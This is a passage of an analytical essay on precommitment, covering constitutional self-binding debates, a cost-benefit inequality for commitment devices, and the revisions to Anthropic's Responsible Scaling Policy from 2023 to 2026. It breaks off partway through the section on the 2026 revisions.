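Second chambers are harder to classify. They slow legislation, which gives an angry majority time to cool off, and many delegates in Philadelphia and Paris gave this as a reason for having one. Jean-Joseph Mounier warned the French assembly that a single chamber might, in a moment of enthusiasm, hand a victorious king a permanent dictatorship. He was arguing for self-binding, but the assembly voted for a single chamber. Supporters of an upper house also expected its members to be calmer than those of the lower house, and proposed higher minimum ages and stricter property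 requirements to ensure this. To that extent they wanted one group to restrain another. Elster noted that the justifications for second chambers have changed over time, so a country may keep a chamber for its useful effects after creating it for other reasons.

Elster did find some constitution-makers who bound themselves. In 1992 the Czech constituent parliament barred the government from running the central bank. The government came from the parliament's majority, so the majority was giving up a power of its own. Elster's clearest case was Hungary, where the constitution-makers of 1989–90 created a powerful constitutional court that could strike down parliament's laws. He called this an explicit act of self-binding and contrasted it with Romania, where in 1991 the assembly kept the power to overturn its court's decisions.

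The Hungarian case is less clear than Elster suggested. The communist government and the opposition parties negotiated the transition before any free election, and according to the constitutional lawyer Gábor Halmai (2018), the opposition wanted to leave the new constitutional order to the parliament that voters would elect afterwards. It agreed only at a late stage to set up the court before a new constitution existed. So the negotiators were restraining a parliament that had not yet been elected. Some of them could expect to sit in it, but none could be sure of winning. A party in that position has good reason to want a strong court even if it has no doubts about its own judgment, because the court will protect it if the other side wins.

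The parties that did win became less willing to accept the arrangement. In *The Rule of Law in Hungary*, Szaniszlai (2016) found that governing parties' compliance with the court and with the two-thirds majority rule for some laws declined between 1990 and 2010. The court's own role also changed. Halmai (2019) uses Hungary to discuss how a constitutional court that protects "national constitutional identity" can help a country abandon shared European principles. These studies don't show what the negotiators intended in 1989, but they are a reason to keep Elster's two questions apart even when the answer to one seems obvious.

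### Restraining oneself in order to restrain others

In 2002 the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro defended the idea of constitutional self-binding in an essay also called *Ulysses Rebound*. His reply to Elster has three steps.

In an ordinary contract, a builder who promises to finish a house by June, in return for payment on that day, restrains both himself and the owner. Each signs because he wants to hold the other to something. A person can therefore want to restrain others and also restrain himself, so evidence that constitution-makers wanted to restrain others does not show that they left themselves free.

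Second, Shapiro argues that people often have to accept limits on themselves to get limits on others, as the delegates at Philadelphia did in the compromises of 1787. The large states, for example, agreed to give every state the same number of votes in the Senate. This reduced their influence, but the small states would not have joined a stronger union otherwise. The constitution also prohibits depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so the large states could not easily take the concession back once the union was safe.

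Finally, officials may want to restrain themselves because their power is more useful to them when people can predict how they will use it. Elster's essay gives the example of China, which freed its agriculture in the 1980s. Farmers did not know whether the policy would last, and many spent their profits on luxuries instead of investing them in the land. The leaders may have wanted to promise not to interfere, but they held all the power, so nobody had reason to believe them. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that England had solved this problem after the revolution of 1688, when independent courts made the government's promises to keep its agreements much more believable.

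Shapiro's argument is enough to refute Seip's "never", but it gives less support to the comparison with Ulysses. The large states would have liked to keep their extra votes, and did not fear that they would one day lose their judgment and misuse them. They gave the votes up in exchange for something else, whereas Ulysses wanted the restraint itself. Only the officials in the third step gain from being restrained, and, like Schelling's house buyer, they gain by changing what other people expect.

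Elster had allowed for this. He thought that stability was the main reason for constitutional precommitment and that problems of credibility, like those of the Chinese leaders, could also matter. Restraining passion is the most important reason for individuals to bind themselves, but he considered it the least important for constitutions. That ranking survives Shapiro's criticism, as do the warning against inferring a motive from a useful effect and Elster's point about permanent prejudices. A majority may guard against its own sudden rages, but rarely against a dislike that it feels all the time and sees nothing wrong with. Bulgaria's 1991 constitution gave ethnic minorities weaker protection than any other new constitution in Eastern Europe because most of the assembly shared the general hostility to Turks. Much of the protection it did give was included because the Council of Europe had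 pressed for it.

The contract in Shapiro's first step is also limited because it protects only the people who sign it. In another compromise of 1787, the delegates barred Congress from ending the slave trade before 1808, and southern delegates gave up their demand for a two-thirds majority on shipping laws. Both sides accepted a restraint to get something they wanted. The bargain harmed the people whom traders shipped to America over the next twenty years, who had no delegates at Philadelphia.

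### What could justify binding people who never agreed?

Later generations have no delegates either. Jefferson concluded that they could not be bound, because "the earth belongs to the living". *The Moment and the Millennium* explains that he thought one generation inherits nothing from another, and that the living get their rights from nature, not from their predecessors. Rousseau called it absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. The political theorist Stephen Holmes used this remark as an epigraph to *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), where he asked why a framework from two centuries ago should have such power over people today.

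Holmes answered that constitutions make it possible for later generations to govern themselves. A group can't decide anything together until it has settled who may vote and how to count the votes. If these rules were open to challenge at every decision, whoever expected to lose would challenge them, and the group would never get to the decision itself. Founders who fix a procedure and make it hard to change therefore enable their successors to make decisions together, which even perfectly rational successors couldn't do without such a procedure.

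In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that settling a procedure is not precommitment. Under a voting procedure any result can stand, while Ulysses wanted to rule out one particular act, swimming to the Sirens. Waldron's point is fair. Holmes's argument gives people a good reason to keep a stable way of electing a parliament, but a much weaker reason to stop that parliament from passing a particular law.

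In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), the philosopher János Kis sets out Waldron's case in detail before trying to answer it. Waldron argued that if the danger is panic, a compulsory delay would deal with it, without judges who can strike down laws permanently. He also thought that constitution-makers should assume citizens will argue about justice in good faith, and that it was presumptuous to assume later majorities would prey on minorities.

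Waldron then made two larger objections. One is that people disagree. Ulysses at the mast is out of his mind and will later be glad that nobody listened to him, but a majority that rejects its grandparents' view of free speech or property has thought about the question and reached a different answer. Pelc's puzzle about which Ulysses to trust has no easy solution here, because the earlier and later views belong to different people, and there is no reason to treat the earlier one as what the community really thinks.

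The other objection is that judges make decisions of their own, so one can't describe them as merely holding the community to its earlier decision. The crew had exact orders and could follow them without forming an opinion. A constitution gives judges broad principles, such as equality, and they have to work out what these mean for a law that the founders never imagined.

The philosopher David Estlund points out that Waldron's argument from disagreement requires that any position on rights can be reasonably rejected. Actual disagreement is not enough to support the argument, since some people may have crazy or vicious reasons for disagreeing. But if Waldron accepts that premise, it is hard to see why majority rule can't be reasonably rejected too, because people also disagree about how much a majority should be free to decide.

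### Kis's repair

Kis accepts that a democracy differs from Ulysses in both of these ways. He denies that these differences are decisive, because the same objections would count against parliaments, which Waldron defends. Most citizens may disagree with a law that most of their representatives support, and representatives are supposed to use their own judgment. Rousseau concluded that people who live under laws made by representatives are not free. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain how people can hand decisions to others and still govern themselves.

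Kis's explanation differs from the Ulysses story in two ways. Ulysses trusted his earlier self because his later self would be irrational, whereas Kis asks which procedure is more likely to produce correct decisions, even if everyone involved is sane and means well. Ulysses also kept control of the crew by giving them exact orders in advance, but Kis thinks it is enough if people can correct the decision-makers afterwards.

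He first compares parliaments with referendums. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet would favour referendums if voters in a large group were as well informed as those in a small one. If each of 101 voters has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority will choose it about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the figure is 99.9 per cent. But someone who casts one vote among millions has almost no chance of deciding the result, and so has little reason to study the question. If that lowers each voter's chance of being right to 49 per cent, a million voters will almost certainly get it wrong. Members of parliament have a real chance of affecting the result, and studying the question is part of their job. Those who want to win elections also have a reason to learn about groups unlike their own.

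But elections can also lead politicians to vote for something they believe is wrong because they need the support of voters who favour it. Kis allows that they may do this for decent reasons, such as believing that the other party would do much more harm. He would tolerate the resulting mistakes in ordinary policy, but not mistakes that deny some citizens equal standing. Judges who do not depend on the legislature can resist this pressure. A member of a small, unpopular group can also bring a case to court and make the judges listen to the whole argument, which she could hardly do in parliament.

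Kis thinks people also need control, even if a procedure gives better results and treats everyone equally. Kis imagines a voting machine that, at random, sometimes counts every yes as a no and every no as a yes. One vote hardly ever changes a result, and the machine treats all voters alike, but they would rightly feel insulted because they want the procedure to respond to what they intended. Voters control representatives by threatening to remove them at the next election. Parliament controls judges by amending the constitution, or by revising a law that they rejected and sending it back to them. Kis thinks amending the constitution should be difficult, but possible for a broad and lasting coalition.

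This explains what a constitution does better than the story of Peter drunk and Peter sober does, and it gives a reason to reject some rules. The German clause that puts basic rights beyond amendment, for instance, would be hard to defend, because no coalition could ever change it by constitutional means. Elster leaned toward the opposite view, because he thought that ethnic and religious minorities seemed to deserve absolute protection, which a two-thirds rule does not give them. Which view one takes depends on whether one is more afraid of a majority that wants to take rights away or of founders who described those rights badly.

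The weakest part of Kis's argument is the claim that people who disagree about results can agree about procedures. He says they can consider who has the time, information and incentive to decide well without first settling which decisions are right. That works for comparing a member of parliament who has a research staff with a voter who has a job and children. It is less convincing for choosing between a few judges and several hundred legislators because, as Kis acknowledges, judges don't learn what politicians learn by having to answer to voters. People will probably weigh these advantages according to whether they expect to like the court's decisions. Kis also assumes for the sake of argument that everybody is public-spirited, so he has no direct reply to Elster's 51 per cent who want to protect their own property.

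Rothwell argues that both sides wrongly assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed. Many commitments come from the world or from society, and people decide whether to fulfil them, break them or find a way to dissolve them. On this view, a constitution can commit people who never accepted it. But Rothwell grants that choice may still matter to whether a government is good, so this does not resolve the complaint that a rule is unfair. The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld goes further and argues that self-government itself extends over time. In his view, a people that lived only by its will of the moment would not be free, because freedom includes giving one's life a purpose that reaches into the past and the future. This argument appeals more to people who see the founders' project as their own than to the descendants of those the founders excluded.

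### The ropes and the wax

People in this dispute often conflate three questions about a rule: who chooses it, whom it restrains, and who bears the loss if it is wrong. A saver with a locked account more or less fills all three roles, but in the case of Ulysses and his crew the roles are divided among different people.

| Rule | Who chose it | Whom it restrains | Who bears the loss if it is wrong |
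|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | The saver | The saver | The saver and her household |
| Ropes at the mast | Ulysses | Ulysses | Everyone on board |
| Wax in the rowers' ears | Ulysses | The rowers | Everyone on board |
| Ban on troops near the legislature, 1791 | The French assembly | The king | Anyone whom the troops could have protected |
| Ban on ending the slave trade before 1808 | The delegates at Philadelphia | Congress | The people whom traders enslaved |
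| Independence of the Czech central bank | The majority in parliament | Its own government and later ones | Mostly people who lose jobs or savings |

Seip's remark is about the first two columns. He thought that the people who choose political rules are never the people those rules restrain. Shapiro showed that the two groups can overlap. But even when they are the same, as with the ropes, somebody else may bear the loss.

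Ulysses bound only himself, but his plan made nearly everyone on the ship worse off. He weighed a pleasure worth 10 against an expected loss of 3, of which the dangerous sea accounted for 2, and he counted only his own life. Suppose there are forty rowers who would drown with him, and each values his life as much as Ulysses values his own. Each rower then faces an expected loss of 2 and gains nothing, since he can't hear the song. The total expected loss is 83, for the same pleasure worth 10.

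An AI company that writes its own release rule may be in a similar position. If it sets a capability threshold too high, people outside the company can suffer most of the harm. If the rule also applies to its competitors, it restrains firms that had no part in writing it.

Ulysses told his rowers about the Sirens, and in Homer none of them objects. But he falsely told them that Circe had ordered him to listen. Their consent to his plan would be worth more if they had known that he could have put wax in his own ears too and stayed free to steer.

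The wax in the rowers' ears is the clearest case on the ship of one person binding others, since Ulysses chose it and the rowers had to put up with it. But they missed only a song, the wax saved them from the rocks, and any of them would probably have asked for it. They had much better grounds to complain about the ropes, even though Ulysses used those to restrain only himself.

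## When precommitment is rational

The rowers gained nothing from the ropes and could have died because of them, so a rule that suits its author may still be a bad one. To judge a rule, we have to compare the mistakes it would prevent with those it would cause, and ask how reliably the device would hold in each case.

Suppose an investor fears that she will panic in the next market crash and sell her shares at the bottom. She is considering a commitment that would put them out of her reach for a year. Let p be the chance that she would otherwise sell in a panic, and T the loss if she did. But selling may turn out to be right, for instance if the company proves to be a fraud. Let q be the chance that the commitment forbids a sale she ought to make, and R the resulting loss. The commitment costs c and may not hold, so let a be the chance that it holds when she panics, and b the chance that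 it holds when she is right to sell.

Without the rule, her expected loss is pT. With it, she still loses T if she panics and the device gives way. She loses R if she is right to sell and the device holds, and she pays c in any case. Her expected loss is then

(1 − a)pT + bqR + c

Binding herself pays if this is less than pT, which means that

apT − bqR > c

The first term is the loss from mistakes the rule prevents, and the second is the loss from mistakes it causes. The calculation assumes that she would make the right sale without the rule. If she would have missed it anyway, the rule does no harm in that case.

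Suppose p = 0.3, T = 100, R = 200 and c = 2, with money in thousands of dollars. She could use an account that is locked to everyone for a year, or give an adviser the power to refuse a sale.

| Device | q | a | b | Mistakes prevented | Mistakes caused | Net gain after the cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 20 | +8 |
| Locked account | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 40 | −12 |
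| Adviser with good judgment | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 24 | 12 | +10 |
| Adviser who gives in easily | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12 | 12 | −2 |

The locked account is worth having only if q is below 0.14. At 0.2 it does more harm than good, but adding an adviser who refuses 80 per cent of panicky requests and 30 per cent of sound ones makes it worthwhile. An adviser who refuses only 40 per cent of panicky requests isn't worth the fee.

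The good adviser helps because they can tell a panicked request to sell from one made for a good reason. A device that is weaker against both doesn't help. If the lock failed half the time, whatever her reason for selling, she would still lose 7 on average at q = 0.2. When the device costs little, the rule is worthwhile only if a/b is greater than qR/pT, which here is about 1.33. The device must therefore be at least a third more likely to hold against panic than against a good reason.

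### The numbers that are hardest to know

The investor can estimate p and T from what she and people like her did in earlier crashes and what it cost them. She may still get p wrong, since John's savers underestimated their own temptation.

Estimating q and R is harder because they depend on situations in which the rule turns out to be wrong. The rule-maker in Amador and colleagues' savings model knows how often each situation will arise, but the investor doesn't. Her estimate of qR also leaves out any situation she hasn't thought of, as Ulysses left out the fire.

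Experience is least useful for judging a rule when its mistakes are rare and large. Suppose one rule forbids the right act in one year out of ten, causing a loss of 200, and another does so in one year out of a hundred, causing a loss of 2,000. The average loss is 20 a year in both cases. After ten years, there is a 35 per cent chance that the first rule has never gone wrong and a 90 per cent chance that the second hasn't. So a long clean record is fair evidence that a rule doesn't often cause moderate losses, but almost no evidence that it will never cause a disaster.

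The locked account stops being worthwhile once qR, the chance of a surprise times the loss it would cause, reaches 28. If the worst loss she can imagine is 200, that takes a 14 per cent chance of a surprise. If it's 2,000, a 1.4 per cent chance is enough, and hardly anyone could rule that out for a situation they haven't thought of.

### Who bears the loss

R also has to include what other people lose. Suppose the loss would be 200, but the investor has only 100 of her own and relatives who lent her money would bear the rest. At q = 0.2, the locked account is worth 8 to her because she counts only half of R, but it loses 12 for her and her relatives together.

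She can also make the opposite mistake. If only 20 of the 100 lost in a panic were hers, she would refuse the account even at q = 0.1, although it would be worth 8 to everyone combined. People who bear only part of the losses may therefore bind themselves too tightly or too loosely, depending on which losses fall on others.

Even within one person, the self that makes a decision can escape its consequences. Schelling (1980) recalled that as a boy he saw a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. He was warm when he decided this. When he woke in the night, too cold to fetch the blanket, he cursed the boy who had removed it and resolved to put it back the next day. But at each bedtime he was warm again and made the same choice, because the warm boy never felt the cold that followed and so never learned from it.

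### Whose judgment is better?

To apply the inequality, someone has to judge which later decisions are bad. Usually the earlier self does this, which makes sense only if the earlier self is the better judge.

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, described a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three seamen hold him down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump with a hot iron to close the wound. Ahab begs them not to do it, even though he is lucid until the iron touches him and knows what will happen if they leave the wound alone. Schelling thought nobody would doubt that the seamen were right, and Ahab shows no sign afterwards of holding it against them. Being lucid and well informed isn't always enough to make someone the best judge, because a person can be too afraid of the next minute, as Ahab was, to give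 the rest of his life its proper weight.

Schelling found other cases much harder. We usually side with the person who wants to eat less against the one who wants dessert, but not when fear of getting fat has become a phobia. Some attempts to give up smoking are so certain to fail that giving in may be better than struggling. People who bind themselves to a programme of exercise or piano practice may find it boring and regret it. Schelling also noticed that he was not an impartial judge of whether to get up when the alarm rings. He wrote only when he was awake, so his writing left out the view of the self that might have preferred to stay in bed. People who write rules for a future emergency are in much the same position, because they write them when they are not in the emergency.

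People sometimes precommit when they are not calm, although the traditional view is that they do so when calm, to guard against what they will do when they are not. Elster questioned that view in 2003. Schelling's examples of what people do in haste and later regret include proposing marriage, joining the foreign legion and betting heavily on an opinion. Each of these acts limits what the person can do afterwards. Someone who enlists in a fit of despair has precommitted himself, and he has to serve out the contract even if he is much calmer a week later.

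Whole assemblies can also act out of fear. In 1789, radical members of the French constituent assembly insisted on roll-call votes, which made it possible to circulate their opponents' names in Paris. Many delegates voted against their convictions out of fear, which helped defeat the proposal for a second chamber. The constitution of 1791 therefore did little to restrain any later majority in a similar mood.

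Expecting to change one's mind is not enough reason to bind oneself. Verbeek imagines an eleven-year-old boy, Mark, who finds girls repulsive but has noticed that slightly older boys do not, so he can predict that he will change too. He would be foolish to vow against it, because different things will be good for him at sixteen and he has no reason to think that his judgment will be worse. Verbeek's office worker does have a reason to distrust his later judgment, because he will have to decide quickly at the door of the bar, with his friends calling to him.

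Verbeek also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. A patient follows them without reconsidering every morning, because the doctor is better placed to judge. But the patient should stop if the doctor prescribes huge quantities of cocaine for a cold, or if something comes to light that would have changed the prescription. The comparison is useful, even if it seems to restate common sense, because it limits the earlier self's authority to matters that the earlier self understood better. The investor knows more today about how panic will affect her, but in six months she will know more about the company. A good rule would keep her from acting on panic and still let somebody act on news about the company.

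### Why people keep a rule they could break

A precommitment device is worth using only if it holds. Shapiro distinguished causal precommitment, such as a locked account, from normative precommitment, in which people give up a right or take on a duty. An investor who merely promises her sister not to sell has taken on a duty, but she can still sell.

Causal devices tend to hold equally well in both cases. Hernán Cortés sank his boats in Mexico so that he and his men could not retreat. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, points out that this had a downside even though Cortés wanted to fight anyway, because it would have been safer to keep a way out in case things went badly. Sunken boats prevent a prudent retreat as well as a cowardly one, so a and b are both close to 1.

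Constitutions depend mostly on normative precommitment. A parliament that has given up the right to pass certain laws still has the votes to pass them, so the commitment holds only if something other than a lack of votes stops it.

Officials might obey a rule because they fear punishment. But other officials would have to punish them, and only rules require them to do so. If every official obeys only for fear of another, there must eventually be somebody whom nobody can punish. Sánchez-Cuenca concludes that people can always override a rule, and that it holds only as long as enough of them expect it to. He thinks this is true even of the German clause that puts basic rights beyond amendment, because parliament could amend that clause first. Lawyers may dispute this reading, but they can hardly deny his further point that a constitution becomes void if enough people decide it is.

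Another answer is reputation. A government that breaks its word may lose everyone's trust. This can deter it, but present bias weakens the deterrent, because the benefit of breaking the rule comes before the loss of reputation. An immediate fine of slightly more than 1 was enough to restrain the person with a β of 0.6, but a later loss would have to be more than 1.67, because he would count only 60 per cent of it.

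Reputation can also hold people to a position that has become wrong. This is partly why the delegates at Philadelphia met in secret. Madison later explained that if they had committed themselves in public at first, they would have felt obliged to stand their ground for the sake of consistency. A public promise may raise b as well as a, particularly if the audience can't tell a good reason for breaking it from an excuse.

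Shapiro himself answers that a genuine decision removes the alternative. Someone who has really decided to go home may still wish for a beer, but he can no longer go to the bar. In the same way, an official who has accepted a rule doesn't weigh up whether to break it. Verbeek objects that this would make weakness of will too easy to cure, since anyone who truly decided to do the right thing would always do it. Shapiro's view also leaves no room for blame. If the man who decided to go home ends up in the bar, Shapiro would have to say that he never really decided, though it is more natural to say that he decided and then failed to follow through.

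Verbeek's objection is right about individuals who lose control. Shapiro's account is more plausible for officials, many of whom do follow rules without considering the alternative. But it doesn't explain how to produce such officials or how long they will stay that way. And someone who can't consider breaking a rule won't break it when he should, which is the same problem as with Cortés's boats.

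People can also keep to a rule while changing what it requires. Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes committing oneself to obey a rule from committing oneself not to change it. A government that writes a ban on Sunday trading into the constitution commits itself only to not changing the rule, because the ban restrains shopkeepers. If it writes in a ban on subsidies to state-owned firms, it also commits itself to obeying the rule. A rule that its author can amend at will has a low value of a, even if the author always obeys the current version.

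In 1985 the American Congress passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which was supposed to produce a balanced budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. But the act exempted some crucial programmes and required cuts only if the deficit was far above target, and in 1987 Congress changed the schedule. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

Sánchez-Cuenca expects such failures because whatever makes a commitment hard to abandon also makes it hard to adopt. Most governments will never pass a rule that needs a two-thirds majority both to pass and to repeal, and if a simple majority is enough for both, the next majority can drop the rule. There are exceptions, such as the constituent assemblies that entrenched their own preferences by a bare majority. Delegation has a similar drawback, since a more independent agent makes the commitment more credible but is also freer to use the power against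 whoever granted it.

### Could she simply decide?

A rule may satisfy the inequality and still be a poor choice if something less burdensome would work. The least burdensome alternative is to make a plan and stick to it. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen and David Gauthier are its best-known defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, they hold that a rational person deliberates in whatever way serves her concerns best, even where this requires an act she would not choose if she considered that act alone.

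The person with a β of 0.6, who would have paid almost 3 to make the early reward unavailable, could save the money by resolutely keeping to his plan. Andreou (2022), in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that paying for a device may therefore be "a needlessly roundabout route". If it can be rational to be resolute, people need devices only when they irrationally fail to be.

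The main difficulty is explaining why someone should stick to the plan when the time comes. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates this problem. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would receive the money hours before you were due to drink, and you could keep it whether or not you drank. By then, you would have nothing to gain from drinking. If you know this tonight, you can hardly intend to drink. Kavka rules out hypnotists and side bets, so you can't use a precommitment device either.

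Gauthier and McClennen accept that you should drink the toxin, because only people who carry out such plans get the million. Many philosophers find this absurd and take it as a reason to reject the theory. Michael Bratman defends a more modest view, on which a rational planner considers how she will view her choice when the plan is over. She would regret spending her pension contributions, so she has reason to stick to her plan to save, but she would not regret taking the million and pouring the toxin away. You can therefore accept resolute choice for ordinary temptation without accepting that you should drink the toxin.

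Verbeek gives a different reason for sticking to a plan. People make plans because they expect to be hurried or confused later, and a plan they reconsidered whenever they felt differently wouldn't help. So they should keep to the plan unless they learn something new. Even then, it may be wise to stick to it if they have to decide at once and are likely to make a mistake.

Critics reply that a person can't create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it, since otherwise anyone could justify a foolish act by first resolving to commit it. The philosopher John Broome tries to avoid this problem by saying that a decision only requires us either to carry it out or to reconsider it. Verbeek answers that this gives a plan no stability, because we could always meet the requirement by changing our minds. A rule that its author can amend at will has the same defect. Verbeek accepts that decisions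 sometimes create reasons. For example, a mother with one treat might decide that Jane will get it if a coin lands tails. If it does, fairness now requires her to give it to Jane.

These replies show that keeping to a plan can be rational but, as Verbeek accepts, not that people will manage it. Kopylov (2022) models someone who is confident of her goals at first but is later tempted to doubt them. Such doubts can make people refuse a commitment device and then give in to temptation. Resolve may therefore fail well before the temptation arrives, without a device to replace it.

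People can be serious about their goals without using a commitment device. Andreou points out that suitable devices may be hard to identify or obtain, and that someone who procrastinates may also put off looking for one.

Delay is another simple remedy. In *Explaining social behavior*, Elster calls it perhaps the most promising defence against emotion, but says people rarely impose delays on themselves, possibly because they lack the means. If the investor had to wait three days before selling, much of her panic might pass, while evidence of fraud would remain. A delay can therefore help her distinguish panic from a good reason to sell, without an adviser. It works badly when the right act is urgent, as it would be if the ship were on fire.

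A nudge, such as a warning on the screen before she confirms the sale, is gentler still. Tuzet argues in *Remote Control. On Precommitment and Constitutions* that precommitment is generally stronger than nudging and can help where nudges are much less effective. Tuzet also calls constitutional precommitment a choice of the lesser evil, which is a good reason to try the milder remedy first.

We can use the inequality to compare these remedies. Suppose the investor resolves not to sell unless she learns something new about the company. This costs nothing and stops her from selling in half of her panics, but it also stops her in one in ten of the cases when she should sell. At q = 0.2 the resolution is worth 11, slightly more than the 10 she would gain from the good adviser. If it worked in only 40 per cent of her panics, it would be worth 8 and she should hire the adviser. So a device has to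 do better than both the best cheap alternative and doing nothing.

Resolve is a poor substitute for precommitment when the purpose is to convince somebody else, as it was for Schelling's house buyer. People who ask others to rely on a rule need to give them something they can check.

### Conditions that a rule can pass or fail

1. Without the rule, people in the same position would choose badly often enough to matter. The author can point to past cases or to a strong incentive. A general worry about human weakness is not enough.
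2. The mistakes the rule prevents are worth more than the mistakes it causes plus the cost of the device. The rule fails if this is true only when the author ignores other people's losses or assumes that there will be no surprises.
3. The author was in a better position to judge than whoever will have to decide later. A rule written in panic, anger or euphoria fails, and so does one that overrides people who are likely to disagree because they know more.
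4. The device prevents a breach, or somebody other than the person bound can detect one and make it cost more than it gains. The same protection applies to weakening or repealing the rule.
5. The device is more likely to give way to a good reason than to temptation. For example, someone who doesn't share the temptation can suspend the rule after checking the evidence. The rule fails if the bound person's word is enough to suspend it, or if nobody can suspend it in an emergency.
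6. People who did not choose the rule but would suffer if it went wrong know what it says and have an effective way to object.
7. No cheaper means, such as a resolution, a delay or a warning, would do about as well. The author can say why each of them would fail.

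## How Anthropic's release rule changed from 2023 to 2026

The best-documented test of a release rule is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic published the policy, the first of its kind, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, usually explaining why. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

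### The promise of 2023

Anthropic grouped its precautions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Once a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, the company had to have the next level of safeguards in place. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if those safeguards were not ready. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

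The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. It also kept the power to revise the policy. Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board. In Sánchez-Cuenca's terms, Anthropic had committed itself to obeying the rule but not to keeping it unchanged. It could also loosen its restrictions if a reckless competitor caused an emergency, an exception it widened in 2024.

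Anthropic hoped that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards faster and that other companies would copy it. It also expected that crossing a threshold would be a good moment to persuade governments to act. The company knew it might never be able to build the hardest safeguards alone, and hoped that by the time it needed them, governments would see the danger and help.

### Tests and margins that did not last

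Within a year Anthropic had broken some of the policy's smaller rules. Anthropic (2026) lists a round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track its compliance.

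The October 2024 revision made the rule more flexible. Instead of specifying its tests in advance, Anthropic now had to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, using whatever tests were best at the time. It explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well.

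Anthropic also dropped the original policy's sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of ability, after finding that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be. It also changed what would happen if a model reached the threshold for copying itself and continuing to run without human help. This would now lead to more testing instead of stronger safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought that this ability, at the level it had first considered, justified ASL-3.

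These are good reasons, and a deadline that makes safety tests worse is a clear example of the harm a rigid rule can do. The drawback of the change is that an outsider can check whether a company ran a particular test by a particular date much more easily than whether the company's argument about its own model is sound.

### New thresholds and an exception for insiders

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-resourced state develop weapons. It also split its AI research threshold in two. The lower one covered models that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and the higher one covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

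The same revision dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models belonging to the level below. Anthropic now said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised only to reconsider its list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise had been the policy's main protection against what Anthropic could not foresee, because it required the company to write the missing tests for a level before its models reached that level.

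A shorter revision in May 2025 narrowed the ASL-3 standard for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the attackers Anthropic had to stop, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the danger at this level came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees.

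Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect that month, so it narrowed the security standard just when it had to start meeting it. The argument about insiders may be right, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, completely rewrote the policy. Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It moved the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights against state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and did not promise to follow them if other companies didn't. It did promise to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever other companies did.

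Two kinds of document replaced the pause commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for the coming months and years. Anthropic publicly grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as binding. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. It covers released models and some that Anthropic uses only internally.

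Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and a single company might find it impossible to build the higher safeguards. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic gave less explanation for some changes. Williams and Freund noticed that it had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, and they found no reason for this in the new text. They also noticed that Anthropic had merged its two research thresholds into one, set at about the level of the higher one. Dropping the lower threshold also removed Anthropic's duty to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

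### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic made small revisions in April 2026. It clarified that it could still choose to pause, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May it adjusted the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

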